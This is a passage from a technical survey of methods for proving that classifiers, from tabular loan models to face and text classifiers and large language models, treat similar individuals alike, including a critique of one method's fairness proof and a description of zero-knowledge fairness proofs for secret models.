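Certified training keeps an ordinary architecture and trains against a provable bound on the worst case, or against a worst case that a solver has found. Benussi and colleagues do the latter. For each person xᵢ in a batch of training data, their MILP solver looks for the similar person xᵢ* whose score differs most from that of xᵢ. Training then minimises

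λ · (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) · |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)|.

They set λ to 1 for the first half of training and then to 0.5. This way, the network first learns to predict. For comparison, they trained some networks without the sensitive features and others with SenSR, an adversarial training method that uses gradient steps to search for similar people. In networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified gap was on average 78,598 times smaller than in those trained without the sensitive features and 27,739 times smaller than in those trained with SenSR. Training took about three hours on average.

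These factors are less meaningful than they look. A gap between two scores can't exceed 1, so some of the networks must have had gaps of about 0.000013 or less, close to the solver's precision of 0.00001. Yet balanced accuracy rose slightly. Both results could occur if a network's scores all lie close to 0.5, because the gaps would be tiny but most applicants could still fall on the correct side of the threshold. In that case the decisions may be no fairer. This would fit with Zhang and Sun's swap tests, in which the method sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

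The final network still needs verification because the solver only searches near training examples, the weights change after every batch, and gradient descent may stop while some gaps are still large. Benussi and colleagues therefore run their global verifier on the finished network. In their experiments, their method beat SenSR for pairs within the similarity threshold used in training. They say this is guaranteed, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees it.

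CertiFair, by Khedr and Shoukry, adds one of two penalties to the training loss. The local penalty bounds the worst prediction loss among people similar to each training example. The global penalty bounds the largest score gap over the whole domain, using the combined network, which contains two copies of the classifier. The table shows test accuracy and the share of regions that the verifier proved fair after training, both in percent. "Swap" means attribute-swap fairness, and "relaxed" also tolerates small numerical differences.

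| Dataset and rule | Accuracy: ordinary | Global penalty | Local penalty | Fair regions: ordinary | Global penalty | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, swap | 84.55 | 82.33 | 83.25 | 1.77 | 97.86 | 95.31 |
| German Credit, swap | 75.30 | 72.66 | 69.66 | 14.81 | 92.59 | 82.71 |
| Compas, swap | 68.30 | 65.08 | 63.82 | 47.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Law School, swap | 87.60 | 84.90 | 86.69 | 34.16 | 70.10 | 86.45 |
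| Census, relaxed | 84.55 | 82.34 | 83.81 | 6.40 | 100.00 | 61.92 |
| German Credit, relaxed | 75.30 | 73.00 | 70.00 | 8.64 | 95.06 | 86.41 |
| Compas, relaxed | 68.30 | 65.08 | 63.19 | 11.14 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Law School, relaxed | 87.60 | 79.92 | 78.69 | 6.87 | 51.87 | 78.54 |

A result of 100% is a global certificate for a trained network. The Census and Compas networks that achieved it lost only two to five percentage points of accuracy, and they didn't give everyone the same answer. The Census network with the relaxed certificate gave a positive answer to 17.4% of people, compared with 20.8% for the network trained the ordinary way.

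A drawback of the relaxed certificates is that, by the chain argument, the Census network's predictions cannot depend on any numerical feature that the rule allows to vary.

For any useful network, the fairness certificate has to come from the verifier, which runs after training. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if the global penalty reaches zero by the end of training. But to get a bound that is easy to compute, they drop the condition that the two people being compared must be similar. The penalty therefore covers the score gap between any two people, and it can be zero only if everyone has the same score.

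The penalty's weight also needs careful tuning. On German Credit with the relaxed rule, a weight of 0.01 gave 95.06% fair regions and 73.00% accuracy. Raising the weight to 0.05 gave 100% fair regions but reduced accuracy to 66.33%, which is worse than always predicting the more common label.

Training on exact counterexamples doesn't remove the need for a proof either. Mohammadi and colleagues use a solver to find the worst attribute swap for people in the training data and add it as a new example. On their Census data, this reduced the share of test cases with a counterexample from 89.40% to 15.34%. On Law School, the share fell from 41.18% to 7.64%, while accuracy rose from 82.72% to 84.99%. Their guarantee comes from the majority vote they apply afterwards.

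### A fair start and fair updates

Zhang and Sun try to avoid the hard step of verifying a trained network. They start with a network that a verifier has already proved fair, then train it with updates meant to preserve fairness. If the initial proof is correct and the updates do preserve fairness, the network stays fair throughout training. They describe this as the first method to achieve global individual fairness with formal guarantees.

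A network with all its weights set to zero is a fair starting point because it gives everyone the same output, but it can hardly learn. Zhang and Sun therefore suggest tiny random weights, for example +e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045 in size), and use Fairify to check whether the resulting network is fair. The table shows how many regions Fairify checked, how long it took, and the accuracy of the networks before and after training. It gives a range where they trained separate networks for different protected attributes.

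| Dataset | Regions | Minutes | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 16,000 | 38.1 | 75.4% | 83.23–83.24% | 83.30% |
| Bank | 510 | 4.2 | 71.0% | 88.51% | 89.00% |
| German Credit | 201 | 2.3 | 75.55% | 75.00–75.50% | 75.50% |
| Compas | 14,000 | 12.0 | 55.6% | 67.75% | 72.53% |
| Health | 6,400 | 14.9 | 68.0% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
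| Law School | 13,394 | 14.5 | 73.7% | 84.40% | 84.41% |

Fairify proved all six initial networks fair, but in 178.1 minutes on a trained Census network it processed only 21 of the 16,000 regions. It found violations in 15 of those and could not decide the other 6.

The initial networks are easy to verify because their output barely depends on their input. Zhang and Sun's network has five hidden layers. With weights of 0.000045, the six multiplications on the way to the output shrink the influence of a Census applicant's features to less than 10⁻¹⁵, even if the features are as large as 1,000. The output unit's constant is 0.000045, which is far larger, so the constant's sign decides every case and everyone gets the same answer. The initial Census network is also about as accurate as a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody.

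For the updates, Zhang and Sun use randomised response. Survey researchers invented this technique so that people could answer sensitive questions without revealing the truth, for instance by letting a coin decide whether they answer honestly. Here, each time a record comes up in training, the algorithm keeps the recorded attribute with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with a random different value. With two values and γ = 0, p is one half, so the attribute is pure noise. With γ = 1, it is correct 73% of the time. Zhang and Sun propose to calculate γ before training so that certain average gradients are zero.

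In the swap tests, changing the protected attribute altered no prediction in any of the nine settings. Training for 100 rounds on Census took about 122 seconds, 2.04% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took about 497 seconds. A network with about 8.4 million parameters reached 84.93% accuracy on Census. In 98 of the 6,512 Census test cases, the method was wrong where other methods were right, and all 98 were high earners it failed to identify.

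These are excellent test results, but the claim is that every possible applicant is treated fairly. That depends on the proof.

### Checking the proof

The proof begins with the correct observation that the protected attribute can't affect the output if it affects none of the units that feed into the output.

The next lemma is that a fair network stays fair after a single update if, for every x, the gradient of the output with respect to each parameter meets at least one of two conditions: the gradients for the different values of the protected attribute add up to zero, or they are all equal. The proof uses the difference between the outputs for two attribute values, which is assumed to be zero before the update.

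Fairify doesn't establish that assumption, because it proves that two people who differ only in the attribute get the same decision, not the same score. An initial network could give men a score of 0.0000455 and women 0.0000454. Its decisions would be fair, but the lemma wouldn't apply to it.

The lemma also relies on a first-order approximation. It estimates the difference after an update from the slope at the old parameters, so if the slope is zero, the estimated difference stays at zero. This is nearly right for small updates, but a difference equal to θ², for example, has a slope of zero at θ = 0 and rises to 0.0001 after a step of 0.01. The Census network goes through roughly 40,000 updates, and the proof doesn't bound the accumulated error.

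Zhang and Sun's main theorem establishes only that the updated network is "expected to be" fair, and its proof requires the variance of the units' values to approach zero. Fairness averaged over random updates is much weaker than fairness after the actual update. If one possible update slightly favours men and another favours women by the same amount, the average network is fair even though both possible networks are biased.

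To deal with the remaining randomness, Zhang and Sun use Chebyshev's inequality. If a single person's contribution to an update has variance σ², the probability that the average over n people changes a value by more than τ is at most

σ² / (n · τ²).

A larger batch makes big changes less likely, but a proof of exact fairness must also rule out small ones, and the bound grows without limit as τ approaches zero. The final proposition nevertheless omits the theorem's qualification and states that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair.

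### An example with one hidden unit

A very small network shows how this can go wrong. Let x be a permitted feature between 0 and 1, let s be −1 for women and +1 for men, and let

y = v · ReLU(w · x + u · s).

The bank approves a loan if y is at least 0.5. With v = w = 1 and u = 0, it approves everyone whose x is at least 0.5, so the network is useful and exactly fair.

The lemma's conditions hold here. For x above zero, the gradient with respect to u is +1 for men and −1 for women, and these sum to zero. The gradients with respect to v and w are both x for either gender. The average gradient for u after randomised response is also zero, but only if γ = 0. With γ = 1, it would be +0.46 for someone recorded as a man and −0.46 for someone recorded as a woman.

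Suppose the classifier takes one training step with γ = 0, Zhang and Sun's learning rate of 0.01 and their batch size of 64. Suppose also, for simplicity, that raising y by one unit would reduce each person's loss by one unit. If the coin flips produce 36 men and 28 women, u rises by 0.01 · (36 − 28)/64 = 0.00125. Ignoring the changes in v and w, a man with x = 0.499 now scores 0.50025 and gets the loan, while an otherwise identical woman scores 0.49775 and doesn't. The 64 flips split evenly, leaving u at zero, only about 10% of the time.

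Chebyshev's inequality doesn't help much. In this example σ² is 0.0001, so the chance that u changes by more than 0.01 in one step is at most 1.6%. For changes of more than 0.001, the bound is 156%, which is uninformative. Over 40,000 steps, even the 1.6% bounds add up to far more than 100%.

The conditions can also fail when only the encoding changes. If the bank records gender as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the gradients with respect to u are 0 and 1, which are neither equal nor opposite, so the same network no longer meets the lemma's conditions.

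A network that starts with v = 0 has a worse problem. It starts out fair because it gives everyone a score of zero. If u is 0.1, though, the hidden unit's value already depends on gender. The gradient with respect to v is that value, which at x = 0.5 is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. These gradients can't average to zero, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and randomised response gives both genders a positive probability. As soon as v moves away from zero, the score depends on gender. No choice of γ prevents this unless the unit is off for everyone, in which case it learns nothing.

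Taken literally, the theorem is even stricter, because it also requires the average gradient for a unit's constant term to be zero. That gradient is 1 whenever the unit is on, so the condition fails for any active unit with a constant term.

### Why the tests come out clean, and a simpler way to get the guarantee

The method can work well in practice even though the proof fails. When γ = 0, gender is random noise in the training data, so relying on it makes predictions worse. If u drifts away from zero, later updates tend to push it back. The effect of gender therefore stays small and changes the decision only for applicants very close to the threshold. If features take only whole-number values, such as age in years, there may be no possible applicant that close, and the final network may be perfectly fair.

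Zhang and Sun did not check whether this is the case. They ran Fairify on the initial networks and tested the trained ones on held-out records, arguing that the theory makes further verification unnecessary. The largest test, on about 43,700 people in the Health data, bounds the violation rate at about 0.007% with 95% confidence. Running a verifier on the trained networks would be a natural next step. FairQuant took four minutes on a Census network of about the same size, though it left most of the domain undecided. There seems to be no published reply to the proof or independent check of the trained networks.

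A bank can get the guarantee more easily by leaving the protected attribute out of the classifier's inputs. Zhang and Sun compare their method with ordinary training on all features, but not with training on the permitted features alone. At γ = 0, their method and training on the permitted features should give almost the same classifier, since the attribute carries no information in either case. A larger γ lets the network learn from the attribute, but if the network satisfies attribute-swap fairness, its decisions can't depend on the attribute.

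Someone who has already trained a network with their method can get the same guarantee by entering the same gender for every applicant, even if the network was unfair before.

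## What can be proved about image and text classifiers?

Images and text don't have a separate column for gender or skin tone that can be deleted, as a table can. In a photograph, skin tone affects thousands of pixels that also depend on the lighting, the pose and everything else in the picture. In text, "she", "my wife" and "captain of the women's chess club" all reveal something about gender. Anyone certifying an image or text classifier therefore has to construct the similarity set (the inputs that count as similar) first, and how meaningful the proof is depends on how well that set is constructed.

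### A line of similar faces

Even a small photograph of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and comparing these numbers is a poor way to judge who is similar to whom. Moving a face one pixel to the left changes nearly all of them without changing the person. Peychev and colleagues therefore define similarity with a generative model, Glow, which converts a photograph into a latent code of 12,288 other numbers and can convert any such code back into a picture. The conversion is exact in both directions, so each person's own photograph belongs to their similarity set.

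The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities with labels such as "pale skin" and "smiling". To find the direction in which skin gets paler, Peychev and colleagues average the codes of all training photographs with the label "pale skin", average the codes of all the others, and subtract. If a is the resulting vector and z is the code of a person's photograph, the similarity set is

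S(x) = {z + t·a, for every t between −1 and 1}.

This is a line segment with the original photograph in the middle. Translated back into pictures, it gives the series of lighter and darker faces described earlier. When two attributes may vary, such as skin tone and age, the segment becomes a disc. For attributes that someone either has or lacks, such as glasses, a developer can simply test both versions instead.

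### From the line to a certificate

LASSI, the method Peychev and colleagues base on this definition, has two steps, like LCIFR. An encoder turns each latent code into a representation of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier uses the representation to predict, for example, whether the person is smiling. The encoder has about 28 million weights, too many for the exact solvers behind LCIFR, so LASSI uses smoothing in both steps.

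The first step is centre smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein developed for networks that output many numbers instead of a label. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of the face by moving it randomly back or forth along its line, with a standard deviation of 0.65 in t, and runs the encoder on each copy. It then finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations, and replaces the encoder's original output with the centre of that ball.

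The centre can't move far between similar faces. Changing t by 1 shifts the noise by about 1.54 standard deviations. By the worst-case formula behind randomised smoothing, a ball that contains a share p of one face's noisy copies contains at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 1.54)

of a similar face's copies, which is more than half if p is above about 94%. So draw a ball around the first face's centre that is just large enough to contain slightly more than 94% of its copies. This ball also contains more than half of the similar face's copies. The similar face has its own smallest ball with at least half of its copies, which can't be larger than the first. Since both balls contain so many of the same copies, they must overlap, and their centres are at most two radii apart. LASSI reports a somewhat larger distance, d_cs, to allow for sampling error and for approximations in finding the balls.

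In the second step, ordinary randomised smoothing of the classifier gives a radius d_rs around the centre within which the label can't change. If d_cs is smaller than d_rs, every face on the line gets the same label, so the original photograph is certified.

Ordinary training does so badly here because it leaves the distances large. On validation photographs, with skin tone as the protected attribute, the average d_cs for an ordinary encoder was 33.4. The noise in its classifier has a standard deviation of 10, so a certificate at that distance requires more than 99.96% of the noisy copies to get the same label. Data augmentation, which adds synthetic faces from each line to the training data, reduced the average distance to 14.5, at which 92.7% of copies are enough. LASSI reduces the distance directly. For each training photograph, it picks ten random points on the line and penalises the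 encoder for the one whose representation is furthest from the original's.

### Tested and certified rates for faces

The table shows results for deciding whether someone is smiling, averaged over five training runs. "Ends" is an empirical fairness rate, the percentage of people whose label is the same at both ends of the line. "Proved" is the certified rate.

| Attributes that may change | Ordinary: ends | Ordinary: proved | Augmented: ends | Augmented: proved | LASSI: ends | LASSI: proved |
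|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 78.4 | 0.6 | 90.1 | 12.2 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Youth | 95.3 | 38.2 | 96.7 | 43.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Blond hair | 83.3 | 3.4 | 93.9 | 9.4 | 99.2 | 94.7 |
| Heavy make-up | 75.8 | 0.4 | 88.3 | 13.7 | 97.9 | 91.3 |
| Pale skin, youth, blond hair | 77.9 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 86.5 |

For skin tone, augmentation removed more than half of the violations that the test at the two ends could find, but it still left nearly 88% of people without a certificate. Its certified rate also varied more between training runs than LASSI's, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points compared with 0.5.

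With skin tone as the protected attribute, all three methods were about 86% accurate. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reached 90.9% when Peychev and colleagues trained it directly on the photographs. A developer who wants certificates therefore loses about five percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all of that loss comes from using Glow's codes and smoothing, which all three methods share, rather than from training for fairness.

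Sampling takes up to six seconds per photograph. That would be acceptable for a single applicant, but evaluating one model on the whole test set could have taken 33 hours. The results cover 312 photographs, every 64th one in the set.

LASSI also works when the developer of the encoder doesn't know what it will be used for. Without labels for the later task, it certified between 91% and 94% of people on seven tasks, such as recognising lipstick or wavy hair, with skin tone as the protected attribute. It did less well on harder problems. With photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, the certified rate fell to 70.6% for recognising smiles with skin tone as the protected attribute. On FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, LASSI certified 95.0% of people when the classifier decided whether someone was over 30, but 65.9% when it chose between nine age groups.

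### A proof about generated faces

A LASSI certificate compares a woman with synthetic versions of herself, not with a real woman who has darker skin, because the real woman's photograph almost certainly isn't on the line. If Glow generates inaccurate images of dark skin, the proof applies to those inaccurate images. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the line may also miss pictures that people would consider similar, that formal guarantees about Glow are hard to obtain, and that certificates may therefore not always carry over to the real world.

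The line can also include changes that it shouldn't. If pale celebrities in the collection smile more often than others, the difference between the two averages points partly towards smiling, and a face that moves along the line both gets paler and smiles more. A smile detector that changes its answer along the line may then be responding correctly to the change in the smile.

The choice of direction makes a large difference. Peychev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction taken from a linear classifier for pale skin, which may carry fewer unwanted correlations. The certified rate for ordinary training rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. With another direction, whose definition accounts for correlations between skin tone and smiling, it rose to 89.0%, and LASSI's largest lead over the other methods for any attribute was 9.7 percentage points. The 0.6% rate therefore clearly reflected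 the first definition of similarity as much as the classifier. Correlations may not explain the whole increase, though, because the lines may also differ in length.

To check whether certificates hold for variants that Glow did not generate, Peychev and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-generated objects for which every true variant is available. The classifier had to name an object's colour regardless of its orientation, which has 15 possible values. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test objects. For one object (0.3%), the label changed between true orientations, and LASSI had not certified any version of that object. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there was only one violation that a false certificate could have covered, and real faces vary in many more ways than coloured shapes.

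### Balls around words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) use embeddings to define similarity. They turn Census records into sentences and train small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000. They aim to prove that replacing the gendered words in a sentence with other gendered words doesn't change the prediction.

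They first train the embeddings so that gendered counterparts, such as "man" and "woman", are close together. For two words at distance d, the training loss is

α·d if the words should count as similar, and max(0, m − d) if they should not,

where α sets the strength of the attraction and m is the distance that unrelated words should keep. After this training, "male" and "female" were among each other's 50 nearest neighbours, and no coordinate differed by more than 0.0003 within these neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train the rest of the network.

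The verifier surrounds the embedding of each word in a sentence with a box that extends a distance ε in every coordinate. It then computes a zonotope, a shape guaranteed to contain all the resulting outputs. Like the symbolic bounds used for tabular networks, zonotopes track which values depend on the same input. A binary search finds the largest ε for which the label provably can't change. If this ε is at least 0.0003, the sentence gets a certificate, which covers all replacements by neighbouring words at once.

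Chen and colleagues tested two transformers on 50 sentences. The model with eight blocks (groups of layers that combine information from different words) received certificates for 90% of the sentences, while the model with ten blocks received them for 12%. Both models were 88% accurate.

The drop from 45 certified sentences to 6 could come from the verifier, the larger model, or both. The verifier is sound but incomplete, and its overestimates build up from block to block, so two more blocks can be enough to make a usable bound useless. The larger model may also depend more on gender, but the drop alone doesn't show that it is less fair. Chen and colleagues mention both explanations and count a sentence as fair only if the proof succeeds.

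A direct test could help separate the two. If a sentence contains one gendered word, testing that word and its 50 neighbours takes 51 runs of the model and gives an exact answer without a verifier. Two gendered words take 2,601 runs, still feasible for a small model. Testing every combination becomes impossible only when many words may change. Chen and colleagues note that there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000. For gender swaps in short sentences, the boxes make the task harder than necessary, because they let every word move slightly and nearly all the points inside them correspond to no word.

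When Chen and colleagues left out the gender terms, accuracy was 82% with eight blocks and 83% with ten. They conclude that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. Their certificates make this doubtful for the eight-block model, because replacing every gendered word with "male" wouldn't change the predictions for certified sentences. About 90% of sentences are certified, so gendered words could improve accuracy by six percentage points only if they corrected most of the predictions for the remaining 10%. The embeddings were also trained differently in this comparison, and the omitted terms may have carried other information, as "wife" does about marriage. Either could explain the lower accuracy.

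The 50 sentences are a small sample, so even if they were drawn at random, the eight-block model's true certified rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Half of the sentences describe high earners, who make up about a quarter of the Census data. The paper also describes the 50 sentences both as held-out data and as part of the training set.

A second experiment shows how a similarity definition can go wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a three-block model to detect toxic comments, and certified 50% of test sentences against replacing toxic words with their neighbours. Their toxic words include "gay", and its neighbours include a common insult. A certificate for an abusive comment can therefore guarantee that the classifier still flags the comment when "gay" replaces the insult, even if the new version is harmless.

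### How far verification is from deployed language models

Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because verifying it was intractable. Some research from 2026 covers larger models but reaches weaker conclusions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether small changes to the embeddings can alter the output of BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). At the largest radius, 0.002, the check succeeded for 40% of the GPT-2 samples.

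These checks fall short of proofs because they rely on an estimate of how sharply the model can curve, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 raised the success rate to 54% but produced some wrong verdicts, while a factor of 2 produced none in 450 checks. That is good test evidence, though the same checks seem to have guided the choice of factor. The balls are also very small. Chen and colleagues needed special training to bring "male" and "female" within 0.0003 of each other, and in an ordinary model they are probably too far apart for a ball this size to contain both.

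*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 that handles quotation marks with a small symbolic program, then proves a result about the modified model for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this doesn't verify the unmodified GPT-2.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit that compares answers to paired prompts, covers GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.1. The LLaMA model has about 565 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and 16,000 times as many as BERT-tiny. GPT-4 is proprietary, so an outside auditor couldn't run a verifier on it whatever its size.

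Language models are hard to certify for reasons besides their size. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier with access only to a model's answers may have to try every text in the domain, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. The paper also argues that limiting how steeply a model's output can change, which gives global certificates for small tabular networks, works poorly for language models. The limits overestimate the possible change more with every layer, and they prevent the model from switching its attention sharply from one word to another, which precise, step-by-step tasks require.

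### Measuring and training away the differences

Most evidence about large language models therefore comes from their answers to prompts, as Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*. A typical example is *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tested 18 models that assess the work of call-centre staff. Changing details that should be irrelevant altered the verdict in 5.4% to 13.0% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness, since two models with similar accuracy (79.45% and 81.16%) changed their verdicts in 10.91% and 6.28% of cases respectively.

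Such a rate is a measurement and has the usual limits of a test. Language models often choose their words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An auditor who sees different answers for a man and a woman should run each prompt several times to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, try to remove the differences by training. They first show that standard reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the answers and the language model learns to score higher, improves answers overall but widens the gap in quality between demographic groups. They then collect about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and label each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer. Where it doesn't, one of their methods adds the penalty

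½(μ − μ′)²,

where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to the two prompts. Scores for different prompts have no common scale, so a refined version rewrites the gendered words in one set of answers and scores both sets under the same prompt.

The training reduced the differences while preserving quality, but this improvement too was measured rather than proved. Even a penalty of zero would guarantee little to an individual. For example, if women always get answers that score 5, and men get answers that score 1 or 9 equally often, both groups average 5.

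### Bounds on the probability of a biased answer

A statistical certificate puts a limit on how often a model gives biased answers. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, start from sets of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention. They leave out questions where the group matters, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. The auditor chooses a probability distribution over such sets, draws some at random, and passes the model's answers to a bias detector, which decides whether they treat the groups differently. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then turns the counts into a range for

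the probability that a randomly drawn set of prompts gets unbiased answers.

If the detector finds bias in 10 out of 100 sets, the probability that a set gets unbiased answers is between 82.4% and 95.1%, with 95% confidence. If it finds none, the lower limit is 96.4%, so up to about one set in 28 could still get biased answers. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works for proprietary models of any size.

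This is a probability bound, not a proof for every prompt, and it applies only to the chosen distribution. In the experiments, the prompts began with random text or with text meant to get around the model's safety training, so the bounds describe behaviour under manipulation and may be far too pessimistic, or irrelevant, for ordinary loan applications. The formula also doesn't account for biased sets that the bias detector misses. If the detector misses one in five, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%.

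In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language for describing such distributions. They argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, and that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models. That seems right for open-ended conversation with a model whose weights are secret, but it is too pessimistic for a model that only sorts applications into "approve" and "refuse", where a developer can control the input.

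### Guarantees about words and populations

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, intervene while the model is writing. Their method runs the model on two versions of the prompt, the original and one with neutral placeholders in place of gendered, racial or religious terms. Before each new token, it mixes the two sets of scores that the model gives to the possible tokens:

mixed score = (1 − λ) · original score + λ · masked score.

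In one experiment, λ was about 0.6, so if the masked prompts for a man and a woman are the same, mixing shrinks the difference between the two applicants' log-odds to 40% of its original size. Suppose that before mixing, the odds of writing "approve" rather than "refuse" are 4 to 1 for the man and 1 to 1 for the woman. After mixing, his odds are about 1.7 times hers instead of four times.

The method also discards tokens that are improbable under either the mixed or the masked version. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using past examples. If the new text comes from the same source as those examples, this guarantees that the correct next token is among the remaining candidates with a probability of, for example, at least 90%.

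This probability bound is valid, but it doesn't ensure that similar people get similar answers. A cut-off of zero would satisfy the guarantee by keeping every token, and would leave all the bias in place. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. Over a 256-token answer, the 10% failure probabilities add up to far more than 100%, so they give no useful bound for the whole answer. If no token passes the cut-off, the method picks the most probable one anyway, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

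The practical results are better than the guarantee suggests. Fayyazi and colleagues measured bias reductions of 30% to 55% across six models. For LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, the share of biased decisions on a question-answering test fell from 27% to 14%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.5%.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) prove a fairness theorem in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, but it concerns a population. In their example, an analyst asks for the life story of a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary. The method takes real population data and removes the effects of sex that the analyst considers unfair. The analyst may, for instance, remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect through education. The method then draws the woman's attributes from the adjusted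 distribution, and the language model writes the story around them.

The theorem covers the removal of all discriminatory effects from the adjusted population model, and it depends on causal assumptions. It doesn't guarantee that two individuals who differ only in sex get the same salary, because each salary is drawn at random. It also doesn't guarantee that the model writes both stories in the same tone.

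### Where a proof is still possible

A language model of any size is provably fair under attribute swaps if its input omits the protected attribute, just as a tabular classifier is. Setting λ to 1 in the method of Fayyazi and colleagues gives this guarantee, provided that a man's and a woman's applications are identical after masking and the model uses the same random numbers for both.

This works only if the masking is thorough. Fayyazi and colleagues insert one placeholder for each token they remove, so a long name leaves more placeholders than a short one, and the two masked applications may differ. A fixed number of placeholders would solve this. Proxies are harder to remove. The captain of the women's chess club is still recognisable as a woman after the software has masked her name and pronouns, and Fayyazi and colleagues note that their method doesn't detect every implicit sign of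 a protected attribute.

Random noise gives a partial version of the same guarantee. Some methods for certifying robustness smooth a language model by deleting random words from its input. Suppose each word is deleted with a probability of 90%, and two applications differ in a single word. In 90% of cases that word is deleted and the remaining texts are identical, so the probabilities of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. However, the model sees on average only a tenth of each application. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues criticise earlier smoothing methods for loose bounds and heavy computation, and propose a more efficient method that certifies robustness to synonym substitutions. To certify fairness, it would need a list of gendered counterparts.

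Enumeration can also give an applicant a local certificate, as it does for a gender column. A bank can replace the applicant's name and pronouns with those of 20 other people and check that all 21 decisions agree. The model's output must be reproducible, so it can't depend on fresh random choices in each run. If the text follows a fixed template, enumeration can cover the whole domain. A form with 50 possible ages, 100 occupations and 20 names has 100,000 versions, which take about 28 hours to check at one second each, but adding a free-text box makes enumeration impossible.

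## Does a certificate still hold when the classifier is in use?

A certificate applies to one function on one set of inputs. When a bank uses a certified loan model, applicants can't see which function it runs, other lenders judge the same people, and applicants change their files to qualify. The proof is still correct, but it may no longer cover what an applicant cares about.

### How an applicant can know which model decided

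Suppose a bank has one certified model and another that is more profitable but discriminates. It could show the auditor the certified model and use the other one, or use different models for different customers. Publishing the weights would expose this, because anyone could rerun a decision, but banks usually want to keep their weights secret.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string that the bank computes from the weights and publishes before launch. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later produce different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an applicant check that a calculation with the committed weights gave a particular result, without revealing the weights.

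With each decision, the applicant receives a radius ε and a proof. Everyone whose permitted features are within distance ε of hers should get the same decision, whatever their protected attributes. FairProof calculates ε by turning the fairness question into several robustness questions. It fixes the protected attribute at each possible value s, finds the distance ε_s from the applicant's permitted features to the nearest change of decision, and takes the smallest:

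ε = min ε_s.

For example, suppose the model uses only income and gender, and approves women whose income is no more than 0.8 standard deviations below average and men whose income is no more than 0.5 below. A woman with an average income is 0.8 above the cutoff for women and 0.5 above the cutoff for men, so ε is the smaller distance, 0.5. The bank would approve every man and woman whose income is within half a standard deviation of hers.

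In a larger network, FairProof finds these distances with an existing algorithm, GeoCert. A ReLU network is linear within regions that have flat faces. GeoCert starts in the applicant's region, crosses the nearest face into the next region, and continues until the nearest unexplored face is part of the decision boundary. Proving exact distances to faces would be slow, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains each face. This is never larger than the distance to the face itself, so the reported radius is never too large.

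The bank then proves that it started in the right region, measured the distances correctly, visited the faces in the right order and stopped at the decision boundary. It also proves that the committed weights produce the decision the applicant received. The proof reveals the number of faces visited but nothing else about the weights.

Generating a proof took between 1.17 and 4.90 minutes on average, and checking one took seconds. For a German Credit network, the proof was only 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, with at most eight units in one hidden layer and two in the other. Before launch, the bank also has to compute a point in every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

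The printed algorithm compares the distances for the different attribute values but doesn't check that the decisions are the same. If the model in the example instead approved men only when their income was at least 0.5 standard deviations above average, it would approve the woman with an average income and refuse her male counterpart. The distances would still be 0.8 and 0.5, so the algorithm would report a radius of 0.5 even though changing gender alone changes the decision. The released code may include the missing check. Adding it would be easy, because the bank already proves one decision and would need to do the same for each attribute value.

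### Larger networks

A newer system, PANDA, replaces the search through regions with bound propagation, so its running time does not grow exponentially. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) lets the bank compute the bounds in the ordinary way and then prove only that they are valid. The table compares PANDA with FairProof and with FairZK (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which proves a bound on group fairness.

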